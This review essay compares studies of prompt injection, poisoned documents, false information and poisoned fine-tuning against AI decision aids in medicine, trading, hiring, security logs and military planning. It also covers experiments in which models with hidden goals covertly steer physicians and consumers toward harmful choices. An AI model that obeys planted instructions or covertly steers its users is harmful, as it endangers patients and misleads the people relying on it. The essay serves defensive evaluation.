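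A defence can also reduce severe harm without reducing the attack success rate. The paper's example is MedGemma-4B, where one filter lowered severe harm from 21.9% to 18.8% but raised the success rate from 64.1% to 65.6%. The benchmark produced 8,515 judgments from 13 models in five configurations, or 131 per model in each configuration, and the percentages fit a split of 67 direct cases and 64 indirect ones. The example is therefore weak evidence, because it rests on two fewer severe harms and one extra success. The results for MedGemma-27B are much stronger evidence. With a filter on both the question and the documents, severe harms fell from 17 to 6 out of 64, while successful attacks went from 36 to 37.

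The absolute rates may be inaccurate. Another language model judged the answers, and the software couldn't parse 27% of its verdicts. The researchers counted all of these as the worst outcome, which is a cautious choice for a safety benchmark but may push the rates up considerably. It can't have raised the rate much for Qwen-2.5-32B under indirect injection, where only one case in 64 counted as severe. Two clinicians who scored 300 answers agreed with each other on whether the harm was severe 97.3% of the time, but this doesn't measure their agreement with the judge. When two other models replaced the judge, they agreed with it on severe harm in 75% to 79% of the indirect injection cases.

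Medical training did not reliably protect models. Under indirect injection, the medical model MMed-Llama-3-8B had the highest rate of severe harm, at 64.1%, and both Meditron models exceeded 50%, while no general-purpose model exceeded 37.5%. Every indirect case began with the poisoned document already in the model's input, so these rates don't measure how often a search would have found it.

### Instructions hidden in scans

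An attack's effect is harder to measure when the model makes the same mistake without being attacked. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) showed models 18 medical images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides, and tried to make them report healthy tissue. The models date from 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core), so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

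The researchers put the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. Some of the text in the images was too faint or small for a person to notice easily. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on an unprotected disc, so an attacker could alter an image before it reached the hospital's systems.

The models missed 17% to 41% of the cancers even without an attack, so the researchers defined an attack's success as the increase in the miss rate.

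| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Reported success rate | Share of otherwise detected cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | about 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | about 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | about 86% |

The last column, calculated from the two miss rates, changes the ranking. The injection made GPT-4o and Reka Core miss about the same share of the cancers they would otherwise have found. Reka Core looks more robust by the reported success rate only because it already missed so many cancers without the injection.

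Faint text worked as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core but less well on the Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it. Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69% to 14% with faint text, which is below its rate with no injection, so some of these differences are probably noise from a small set of images. An instruction in the preceding image did less damage overall. Telling the models to behave ethically cut successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not help the other three.

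Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment measured only missed cancers. It didn't test how easily an attacker could cause false positives that lead a hospital to order unnecessary biopsies.

### Control of the prompt or the training

Attackers with more access succeed even more often. Yang and colleagues tested models on real patient notes under normal use, with malicious instructions in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Judging from the percentages, each test used about 200 notes.

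GPT-4o normally recommended vaccination for 88% of patients. Malicious instructions reduced this to 6%, and fine-tuning on poisoned data reduced it to 20%. Its recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 1% to 61% with the instructions and to 60% with the fine-tuning. Its recommendations of MRI scans rose from 30% to 94% and 97%, respectively. Fine-tuning on clean answers did not cause similar changes, so the harmful examples were responsible rather than the extra training.

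A few models resisted malicious instructions for the wrong reason. PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model, recommended the dangerous combination for only 11% of patients under such instructions, up from 2.5%, but Yang and colleagues found that it was bad at following any instructions. Poisoned fine-tuning, which does not require the model to interpret a prompt, raised that figure to 74%.

Other models already performed poorly before any attack. Llama-2 70B recommended vaccination for just 8% of patients when it wasn't under attack, about as often as GPT-4o did when it was. The study defines success as reversing a recommendation that the model would otherwise have made, so the instructions could succeed more than 90% of the time against Llama-2 70B while changing the advice for only about 15 patients in 200. The same success rate against GPT-4o means changing the advice for far more patients.

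### False documents without instructions

The attacks so far relied mostly on telling the model what to do. An attacker can instead give it false information. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* reports on a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health that tested this with three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one made-up recommendation inserted, health myths collected from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors.

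The models accepted false claims about 32% of the time overall, almost 47% of the time when the claims appeared in discharge notes and 9% when they appeared in Reddit posts. The worst models accepted up to 63.6% of false claims, and OpenAI's GPT models accepted the fewest. The models were also more likely to agree when the question included an endorsement from someone claiming to be a senior clinician. Eyal Klang, who co-led the work, concluded that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does.

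The comparison with Reddit doesn't quite prove Klang's view, because the discharge notes contained newly invented errors while the Reddit posts contained well-known myths. A model's training data probably includes many articles that debunk the myths and none about an error that a researcher made up last year. To isolate the effect of the source, a test would have to put the same false sentence in both places. The effect of the senior clinician's endorsement is better evidence for that view, because there the phrasing of the question changed.

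Accounts of the study disagree about its size. The Straits Times reports 20 models and more than a million prompts. A viewpoint article, *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, also reports 20 models but 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers' own press release, reports nine models. According to a trade summary, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions.

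### Sham guidelines

A model might do better if it could compare the false document with the real one. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues tested this in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, using 500 emergency and hospital cases. For each case, 21 models chose between two guideline extracts, presented as the output of two tools. One extract was authentic, and the other was a copy with one harmful change, such as a wrong dose or a deleted allergy warning.

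The models chose the sham in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. This rate is lower than the 94% in the simulated consultations, but only slightly better than the 50% expected from random choice. Much of the models' behaviour had nothing to do with the content. They picked whichever extract came first in 72.7% of decisions, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 96%. The models were right 82.3% of the time when the sham came second and 36.7% of the time when it came first.

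Rejection rates depended heavily on the type of change. The models rejected 93% of the extracts labelled as outdated. When the sham extract contained an inserted instruction, the best models rejected it in 98% of cases and the worst, the old Mixtral-8x7B, in 12%. When a warning had been removed, every model's rejection rate fell between 38% and 50%. Better models are evidently much better at detecting a suspicious command but no better at detecting a missing warning, even with the complete text beside it. A common explanation in the failed cases was that the two extracts were identical or equivalent.

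Eleven of the 21 models scored exactly 40% on the missing warnings. Most likely, they could not distinguish the two extracts and picked the first, and the sham happened to come second in about 40% of those cases. If so, the scores do not show a preference for the dangerous version.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* gives failure rates of 54.2% to 61.7% for the safety-critical changes in its abstract, but its appendix table implies 46% to 58%. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures average to the overall accuracy the paper reports. In either case, the models did about as well as guessing on the changes that could hurt a patient most.

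### Drug advertisements

The labelled drug advertisements in the Mount Sinai experiment, which were neither false nor instructions, had a much smaller effect. The full study covered 33 scenarios and 258,559 queries, and in its main test the models had to recommend one of four named drugs. But HealthDay reports that in four combinations of model and scenario, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to being chosen every time.

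The advertisement raised the drug's share of choices from 35% to 47.6%, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. It changed about a fifth of the 65% of choices that would otherwise have gone to another drug. The 47.6% share is not a success rate, because the models would have made most of those choices anyway.

In the part of the study with free written answers, those that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers. Only 29.9% of the answers that recommended the drug disclosed the advertisement. A doctor reading one that didn't would have seen a case for the drug written partly by its manufacturer, with no indication of the source.

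ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that in an earlier version of the study, ads shifted the recommendations of Google's models most, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's changed comparatively little. The researchers did not examine whether these shifts affected actual prescriptions.

### Mistaken clinicians and unsafe orders

A false statement can also reach the model through the doctor. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They first asked each model to list possible diagnoses and next steps. Then they showed it the same case with a clinician's reasoning, and told it to do its own analysis anyway. They ran the eight models in 21 settings, which mostly differed in how much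 the model reasoned before answering.

In the harmful condition, the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that could delay treatment or injure the patient. The paper calls this condition "adversarial", although it simulates an inexperienced colleague rather than an attacker. A doctored referral letter with the same error would give the model much the same text.

With the flawed input, the correct diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the effect was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 with more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Good input from an expert raised the average by 20.4 points, though some of that gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis.

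The problem is hard to fix because a model that ignored clinicians could not be misled by their bad suggestions but would also lose the benefit of their good ones.

The models repeated harmful next steps more readily than wrong diagnoses. Independent clinicians had rated how much harm each step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could cause death, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. These rates include steps that appeared in only a minority of the 20 runs per case. Across all settings, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. A hospital could therefore run the model many times and keep only the advice that recurs, though this would cost more. This works if the mistakes are inconsistent, but it would not stop an attack that succeeds nearly every time,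 as in the simulated consultations.

Lopez and colleagues also found that when the clinician explicitly expressed doubt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost and still benefited from expert input. An attacker has no reason to sound unsure, but a hospital could add a note of uncertainty to every clinician's input by default.

*LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, a preprint, put cases with a safety or ethical dilemma to 20 models in 10.1 million runs. Six of the seven versions of each case applied social pressure like that in the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, such as an order from an authority or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. The models gave harmful responses most often under those two kinds of pressure. In most runs, the prompt also contained a short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe. The models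 gave potentially harmful responses in 16.6% of runs without the reminder and 10.1% with it.

The pressure itself explains little of this. Without the reminder, the neutral versions of the cases already produced harmful responses in 14.3% to 16.0% of runs, so the study mostly measured how often the models handle these dilemmas badly without pressure. The reminder lowered the neutral rate too, to between 8.3% and 9.6%. Adding one sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, so this reduction is worth having, but it leaves about one response in ten potentially harmful.

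### Why the rates range so widely

| Test | What someone planted or changed | Outcome counted | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | Instruction in the patient's message | Unsafe recommendation | 3.7% | 94.4% |
| Lee, Jang and Choi, direct | Instruction in the question | Severe harm | – | 64–99% |
| Lee, Jang and Choi, indirect | Instruction in a document | Severe harm | – | 2–64% |
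| Clusmann and colleagues | Instruction in a prompt or image | Missed cancer | 17–41% | 57–92% |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Malicious prompt, or poisoned fine-tuning | Dangerous drug combination | 1% | 61%, or 60% |
| The Straits Times | False advice in a discharge note | Acceptance of the advice | – | 47% |
| Gorenshtein and colleagues | One of two guideline extracts | Choice of the sham | 50% by chance | 40.6% |
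| HealthDay | Labelled advertisement | Choice of the advertised drug | 35% | 47.6% |
| Lopez and colleagues | Flawed clinician reasoning | Correct diagnosis absent | – | 5.4 points higher |
| *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, no reminder | Social pressure in most versions | Potentially harmful response | 14–16% | 16.6% |

Much of the variation in these rates comes from differences in the attacker's access. Models give in most often when the attacker can rewrite the user's message or the model's standing instructions, both of which developers train models to obey. They give in less often to a planted document, and less often still to an advertisement next to the case. The benchmark by Lee, Jang and Choi comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it tested the same 13 models under both direct and indirect injection. Severe harm was more common under direct injection for every model. However,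 the direct attacks started from medical exam questions and the indirect ones from questions about published research, where it may be harder to produce advice that injures someone.

Some of these kinds of access are harder to get than others. Code in a patient's browser gives an attacker nearly complete control, but someone has to install it, and it affects only that patient. A false guideline on the web succeeds less often per reading but may reach thousands of readers. The attack with the highest success rate in tests may therefore not be the one that would do the most damage.

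The apparent authority of the source matters too, although the evidence is more mixed. Models often accepted false advice in discharge notes, orders from an authority produced more harm than neutral requests, and most models recommended thalidomide when given invented research. Yet in the sham-guideline test, models rejected false endorsements and invented citations more easily than missing warnings. Authority seems to help a claim when the model has nothing to compare it with, but when the model also has the authentic text, an added endorsement is another visible difference.

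Newer models give in less often in some tests, but not in all of them. With enough reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept the right diagnosis when a clinician left it out, while GPT-4o often lost it. Strong reasoning models also rejected nearly all guidelines that contained an inserted command. But GPT-5 recommended thalidomide five times out of five when the instruction arrived in the patient's own message. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 was easier to manipulate than the older Llama 2 models, and that GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4. A model that follows its user's instructions more faithfully will also follow an attacker's instructions more faithfully if they appear to come from the user.

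A model's size is also a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Under indirect injection, Llama-3.1-70B caused severe harm 37.5% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the 8B version. Among the Qwen models, the mid-sized one did best.

The scoring method can change a result as much as the choice of model does. GPT-4o missed 89% of the cancers under attack, but the injection caused only 67 percentage points of that. Counting only the cancers that the model would have found without the injection gives an attack success rate of 86%. All three figures are correct, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model most needs the total miss rate, whatever its cause. Measuring how much an attacker can achieve requires a comparison with the miss rate without injection, which several of these studies don't report.

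All the figures describe what a model wrote in a test, usually about an invented patient, where no doctor could overrule it. The tests also don't cover the latest products. Among the studies that list their models, the newest models tested are Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025, and the tests of those three simulated a mistaken colleague rather than an attacker.

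## What do tests show in finance, hiring, security and defence?

The best available tests from finance, hiring and security also include GPT-4o-mini, which failed against every attack in the simulated medical consultations. In most of these tests it resisted planted commands much better than it had in the consultations, but it still readily accepted false information. The evidence from defence is more limited.

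### Trading and credit

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a trading agent, in which a language model reads prices and news and places orders. The agent makes the judgement that a decision aid would pass to a trader, but it isn't strictly an aid because no person reviews its orders. The attacker could only post text in public and didn't know which model the agent used. The agent chose whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American stocks, and an attack counted as successful if it changed that choice or the number of shares.

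Invented news and other false market information changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, while planted instructions did so in only 14% of 3,000. The decision never changed in 150 repeats with no attack, so random variation explains very little of this. False information probably worked more often because the agent's own instructions were to act on news, so it could act on a false report without breaking any rule.

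In another 990 runs, the researchers intended each false report to cause either a purchase or a sale. The agent's decision changed in 543 runs (55%), but it took exactly the intended action in fewer runs, 474 (48%).

More capable models were not reliably safer. On five strong attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65% of the time, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%. A test that labels its attacks can also make a model look immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that came at the end of its input under a label marking it as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared unlabelled at the top of the news.

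Signs of credibility seemed to matter more than the claim itself. Removing them from one false report cut its success rate from 100% to zero, but Wang and Saxena tested each version only five times, on a single stock.

The manipulated trades didn't always lose money. Over two months, repeated false good news left accounts of $10,000 an average of $1,309 better off than they would have been without the attack, largely because one of the six stocks did very well. Repeated bad news left them $309 worse off. A trader sees the price within seconds, much sooner than a doctor learns whether an antibiotic has worked, but a profit can hide a manipulated decision. Traders also have less time to check, because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes, and an attacker who watches the market can post again. In *TradeTrap* (2025), an earlier simulation, an agent fed coordinated fake news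 did worse than it did with genuine news.

Tests of credit models report higher success rates but resemble real fraud less. In *Boundary on the Table* (2025), an algorithm that could see only the model's decisions changed the data in credit-card applications. It succeeded in about 96% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. One model that it fooled every time had been only 53% accurate before the attack. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, calls its own attacks "stylised approximations" because they leave out the checks that real borrowers face. For example, an algorithm can raise an applicant's income freely, but a lender may ask for a payslip. The high success rates therefore show that the models are fragile, but they don't estimate how many dishonest applicants would get a card.

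Sound measurements for fraud-detection models are harder to find. Feedback in lending is slower than in most of medicine. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. But the applicant learns the decision quickly and can apply again with different figures.

### Job applications

A job candidate controls the whole application, including any text that a recruiter can't see. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models, some at several reasoning settings, on comparing real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements. The models graded each of 150 pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if planted text raised the grade. The success rate ranged from 6.6% to 99.6%, depending on the model and the text.

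An instruction to rate the candidate highly raised the grade GPT-4o-mini gave in 13% of cases. Invented work experience raised it in 40%, and a claim that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements raised it in 97.5%. Reasoning made some models much more resistant. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time when it reasoned minimally and about 21% when it reasoned at length.

These success rates can understate how easily attacks manipulate a lenient model, because a candidate who already has the top grade can't rise. In a related sample, one DeepSeek model gave 34% of candidates the top grade with no attack. If the same share applies here, an attack on that model could raise the grades of at most 66% of candidates. The strongest attack raised 53%, which would be about four in five of those who could rise.

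It is also hard to tell which of the higher grades were undeserved. Three people with hiring experience graded 61 of the pairs, and all three gave the same grade to only 20. They agreed that 19 pairs were unsuitable. The models graded 5% of those 19 as potential or strong matches without an attack and 42% with one. This is the best evidence that planted text helps unsuitable candidates get through, but 19 pairs is a small sample. Rankings can also change without an attack. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that changing the order of the résumés changed the results for the same qualifications.

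Employers usually compare candidates with each other, so one candidate's gain depends on what the others do. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. When all ten candidates had the same experience and one added a sentence of praise, that candidate rose in 86% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 7% with GPT-4o-mini. A direct order to the model worked in 85% of rounds with DeepSeek and 60% with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more candidates did the same, and with DeepSeek it almost vanished once about eight in ten did. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found hidden injections in only about 1% of real résumés, so a lone manipulator is the more realistic case for now.

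Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates occasionally overtake stronger ones, but one of their own results looks much worse than that. They mixed five candidates who had ten years' experience with five who had five years'. With DeepSeek, a direct order moved a weaker candidate up by an average of 6.5 places. Even if the five weaker candidates had started in the bottom five places, their average rank would have been 8th:

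(6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10)/5 = 8.

If the reported average covers all five equally, the manipulator therefore finished at about 1.5 on average, ahead of nearly every stronger candidate.

Employers rarely find out when they have rejected a good candidate, whereas doctors often see whether a patient recovers. No single application is urgent, but an employer that receives many has little time for each. Candidates can get some feedback by sending different versions of their applications to many employers and seeing which ones lead to interviews.

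### Security alerts

Security teams use language models to sort and summarise logs, the automatic records of activity on a network. An intruder can write part of a log, because it may record the web address they requested or the username they tried. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in such fields and gave the logs to GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry harmless, omitted or played down the intrusion in a summary, or recommended doing nothing.

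The average success rate of the attacks was 26.6% without defences and 11.8% with the strongest of three simple defences. These averages understate the risk because they include methods that hardly ever worked, which a real intruder would avoid. When the model classified log entries without a defence, plain orders to ignore its task never succeeded, but false claims of authority made it call 68% of malicious entries harmless. Text that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 96% of summaries without a defence and 38% with the strongest one.

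The manipulated summaries usually left out the intrusion or played it down rather than calling it harmless, which gives an analyst little to object to. The sham guidelines with deleted allergy warnings caused the same problem in medicine.

The study reports no rates for malicious entries without planted text, but the entries with failed orders are a reasonable substitute. The model never called any of those entries harmless, so the attack probably accounts for nearly all of the 68%. The bigger limitations are that the logs were artificial and that Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, a fairly old one. *LogJack* (2026) presents a benchmark of 42 planted texts for assistants that read cloud logs and can also run commands. An attack on such an assistant could do damage before an analyst reads anything.

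Unlike referral letters, which mostly come from honest doctors, the entries a security assistant is meant to find come from attackers. An intruder can try again by sending one more request, though usually without seeing what the assistant wrote. The analyst may have only minutes to contain a break-in. A successful attack also prevents feedback, because nobody investigates an alert that the assistant has dismissed.

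### Military planning and targeting

Armed forces are already exploring AI decision aids. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists British trials of tools that combine intelligence from several sources, and a June 2025 contract between the Pentagon's AI office and OpenAI that covers support for decisions in war.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a planning aid under deception. The researchers gave nine models 136 anonymised situations from real conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action. A score from 0 to 1 covered target choice, force allocation, timing and protection of the side's own troops. The researchers then replaced part of the information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

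Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, scored 0.84 with intact information and 0.48 when 40% of it was contradictory. It scored 0.74 when the same share was missing, so contradictions lowered its score much more than gaps did. According to Li and colleagues, models tended to pick one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the conflict instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious.

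This test measures how much false facts confuse the models, not whether an opponent could steer them towards a particular decision, because the software chose at random which facts to replace. A real opponent could do more damage with each false report by choosing the facts that matter most, but might struggle to falsify 40% of what a headquarters knows. The test also had no comparison with human planners, who would presumably do worse with false reports too. Three of the nine models under test also scored the answers. The researchers checked AI judges against human experts on 27 of the situations, but only on the laws of war, not on the quality of the plan.

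The measured results on deceptive sensor data come from simulated civilian vehicles and scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a printed pattern that hides a vehicle from image-recognition software. The pattern was designed for an SUV but also worked on a sports car and a minibus in a driving simulator. It seems to have worked less well on a physical model at 1:18 scale. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used the same simulator and 1:24 models of an Audi, and measured success by how poorly the software then detected the car. Neither paper tested a military sensor or a targeting aid. A pattern that defeats one camera may fail against a system that also uses radar or heat sensing.

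Deliberate deception of a commander's AI aid is still hypothetical in this research. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses how synthetic pictures of rocket launchers could mislead an opponent about how many launchers there are and where. It gives reasons to take the idea seriously, including the long history of dummy tanks and mock airbases, but reports no success rate. Armed forces may have unpublished test results.

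The biggest difference between war and medicine is the opponent, who may have a state's resources and will change tactics when a deception fails. Commanders may have to act before anyone can confirm a report. They also get poor feedback, because a strike on a decoy can look like a success until someone inspects the site.

### What carries over from medicine

The finding most likely to carry over is that false information can work where a command fails. The results for GPT-4o-mini without defences allow a rough comparison:

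| Test and outcome | Planted command | Other planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena: trade changed | 14% | 62% (false market information) |
| Mu and colleagues: grade raised | 13% | 97.5% (false job requirements) |
| Pandey and Bhujang: malicious entry called harmless | 0% | 68% (false claim of authority) |
| Baxi and colleagues: rank raised | 60% | 7% (praise) |

Baxi and colleagues found the opposite, but the sentence of praise they tested contained no facts the model could use. In medicine, models likewise accepted invented advice in discharge notes, and the best models rejected inserted commands but missed deleted warnings. The same should hold in any field. Developers can train a model to reject commands in a document, but the model can't identify an invented arrest or laboratory result without another source.

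*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of industrial documents, also suggests that the field matters less than the planted text. Attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65%). Average success rates for the six tasks, which included customs classification and quality inspection, ranged from 59% to 70%. Falsified content was the most successful type of attack in every task, with success rates of 74% to 97%.

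The benefit of reasoning should carry over only partly to other settings. More reasoning protected GPT-5 from a clinician's mistakes and GPT-5 Mini from most planted text in job applications, but in both cases the input also contained genuine evidence that contradicted the error. A false news report may contradict nothing the model can see, and Wang and Saxena give this as the reason GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o overall.

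Attack success rates should not carry over from one setting to another, even for the same model. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier published results, and it predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time in an undefended test, but the real model never followed them. A bank therefore can't estimate its risk from a hospital's figures.

The form of the output matters too. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions instead of writing text. Planted text shifted the probabilities but made Jev choose the attacker's action in only 1.8% of fresh calls, or 3.5% after the attack had adapted to Jev's scores. Findings about chatbots may therefore overstate the risk for such an aid. They are also a poor guide to a credit model that reads only numbers, which is more like the classifier that misjudged a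 mole.

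## Do the people using the aid notice?

Most of the tests so far end when the model gives its advice. The usual assumption is that a competent person will recognise bad advice and reject it before acting on it. American medical organisations rely on this assumption in how they describe AI. According to Medical Economics, the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because AI should assist a physician's judgement and not replace it, and the American College of Physicians takes a similar position.

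In experiments, people often follow advice that someone has deliberately steered, and they rarely suspect the steering. It is less clear how well these results apply to decisions involving real patients and real money, or what would make people more resistant.

### Physicians advised by a hostile model

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested the assumption on doctors. The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, and all had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as strokes and severe head injuries. They read anonymised cases from that field and made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment, with an AI model to consult.

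Every physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions. The researchers instructed the model to steer physicians towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. Experts determined by consensus which options were correct and which harmful.

| | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
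| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (calculated from the rows above) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decision points at which the model had a target. After statistical adjustment, the adversarial model raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). The rate of correct decisions fell by 58 points, a larger change because some physicians moved to options that were neither correct nor the attacker's target. An attacker who only wanted to keep patients from the right treatment would therefore have succeeded more than 49% of the time.

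Some physicians seem to have been much more resistant than others. Each faced about 11 targeted decisions, so probably five or six per condition. If every physician had the same 49% risk of making a harmful choice at each decision, only four to eight of the 225 would have made no harmful choices in the adversarial condition. The actual number was 35. Some of these physicians may have had easier cases. Clinical experience does not seem to explain the difference, since Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection associated with it.

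Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 may have noticed something too late, or taken the odd advice for an ordinary error, which is a reasonable guess because AI models make so many. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a doctor's commentary on the preprint, Hudes counts this as two out of all 225 physicians, or less than 1%. If a hospital relied on its staff to report an attack, they would probably report wrong answers without suspecting an attacker.

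The study used written cases, so the harm on a real ward could be lower or higher. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient, repeat a scan, ask a nurse whether the plan looks odd, and change course if the patient gets worse. These checks would probably prevent some of the harm, but interruptions and time pressure make doctors less likely to check.

The physicians also didn't know that the model might be hostile. This is realistic for the first attack on an unsuspecting hospital, but less so for staff who have heard of an attack elsewhere. The same physicians used the aligned version, which directed them to correct options. Anyone who started with that version had good reason to trust the model when its instructions changed.

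The 49% is an estimate for a strong attacker, because the attacker in this experiment controlled the model's instructions, as an operator, vendor or insider could. An attacker with that access can have the model keep arguing for its target throughout a conversation and answer the doctor's objections. Someone who plants a false guideline in a document library has much less control, and the medical benchmark by Lee, Jang and Choi found far less severe harm from planted documents than from direct injection.

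Both conditions also included AI advice, and the aligned model had instructions to steer towards the correct answer. That makes it better than any real aid, so the fall from 83% to 25% overstates what a hospital would lose compared with ordinary software or no software. The rate of harmful decisions is less affected, because it would be very surprising if specialists working alone chose a harmful option in their own field half the time.

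### Advice about money and personal problems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) found a similar effect in everyday decisions. Its 233 participants each faced three scenarios, about either money (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a fight with a close friend). Every scenario had one best option and three worse ones. In the financial scenarios, the worse options were a product that didn't exist, one that was excessive and one that made the buyer dependent on a subscription.

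Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI advisor and then rated them again. A neutral advisor tried to benefit the user. A manipulative one had a hidden goal of promoting one of the worse options, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

| Scenarios and advisor | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Called the advisor helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
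|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The psychological tactics made almost no difference to people's choices. They may have made people more suspicious in the financial scenarios, where 11 of 38 people were suspicious with the tactics and 5 of 38 without, but these numbers are too small to be sure. Someone who watches for flattery or a hard sell would miss much of the risk, because an advisor with a hidden goal did about as much damage without these tactics.

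Most people called the manipulative advisors helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) examines what a hospital learns when its clinicians say they are satisfied with a model. On this evidence, the hospital learns very little about whether someone has tampered with the advice. The last column of the table may understate how many people were suspicious, because Sabour and colleagues never asked directly about ulterior motives and counted only the people who brought them up.

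The reported size of the effect varies between versions of the study. The preprint's results section gives the figures in the table, but its abstract gives a smaller gap for harmful switches in the financial scenarios, from 35.8% with the neutral advisor to 62.3% with the hidden goal. *PNAS* published a revised version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, that version reports that the manipulative advisors raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times, and the share preferring one by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

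The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reported this as people choosing badly five to eight times more often, which confuses odds with frequency. The odds are the share who choose badly divided by the share who don't. When the share who choose badly rises from 28.3% to 61.4%, as in the table, the odds increase fourfold, from 0.39 to 1.59, but people choose badly only about twice as often.

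Harmful switches were more common in the financial scenarios (49.4% across all three advisors) than in the emotional ones (32.2%). Sabour and colleagues suggest that people see AI as objective about numbers and trust their own intuition about relationships. The options themselves could also explain the difference, since most adults know without advice that blaming themselves won't settle a quarrel but can't tell from a conversation that a fitness tracker doesn't exist.

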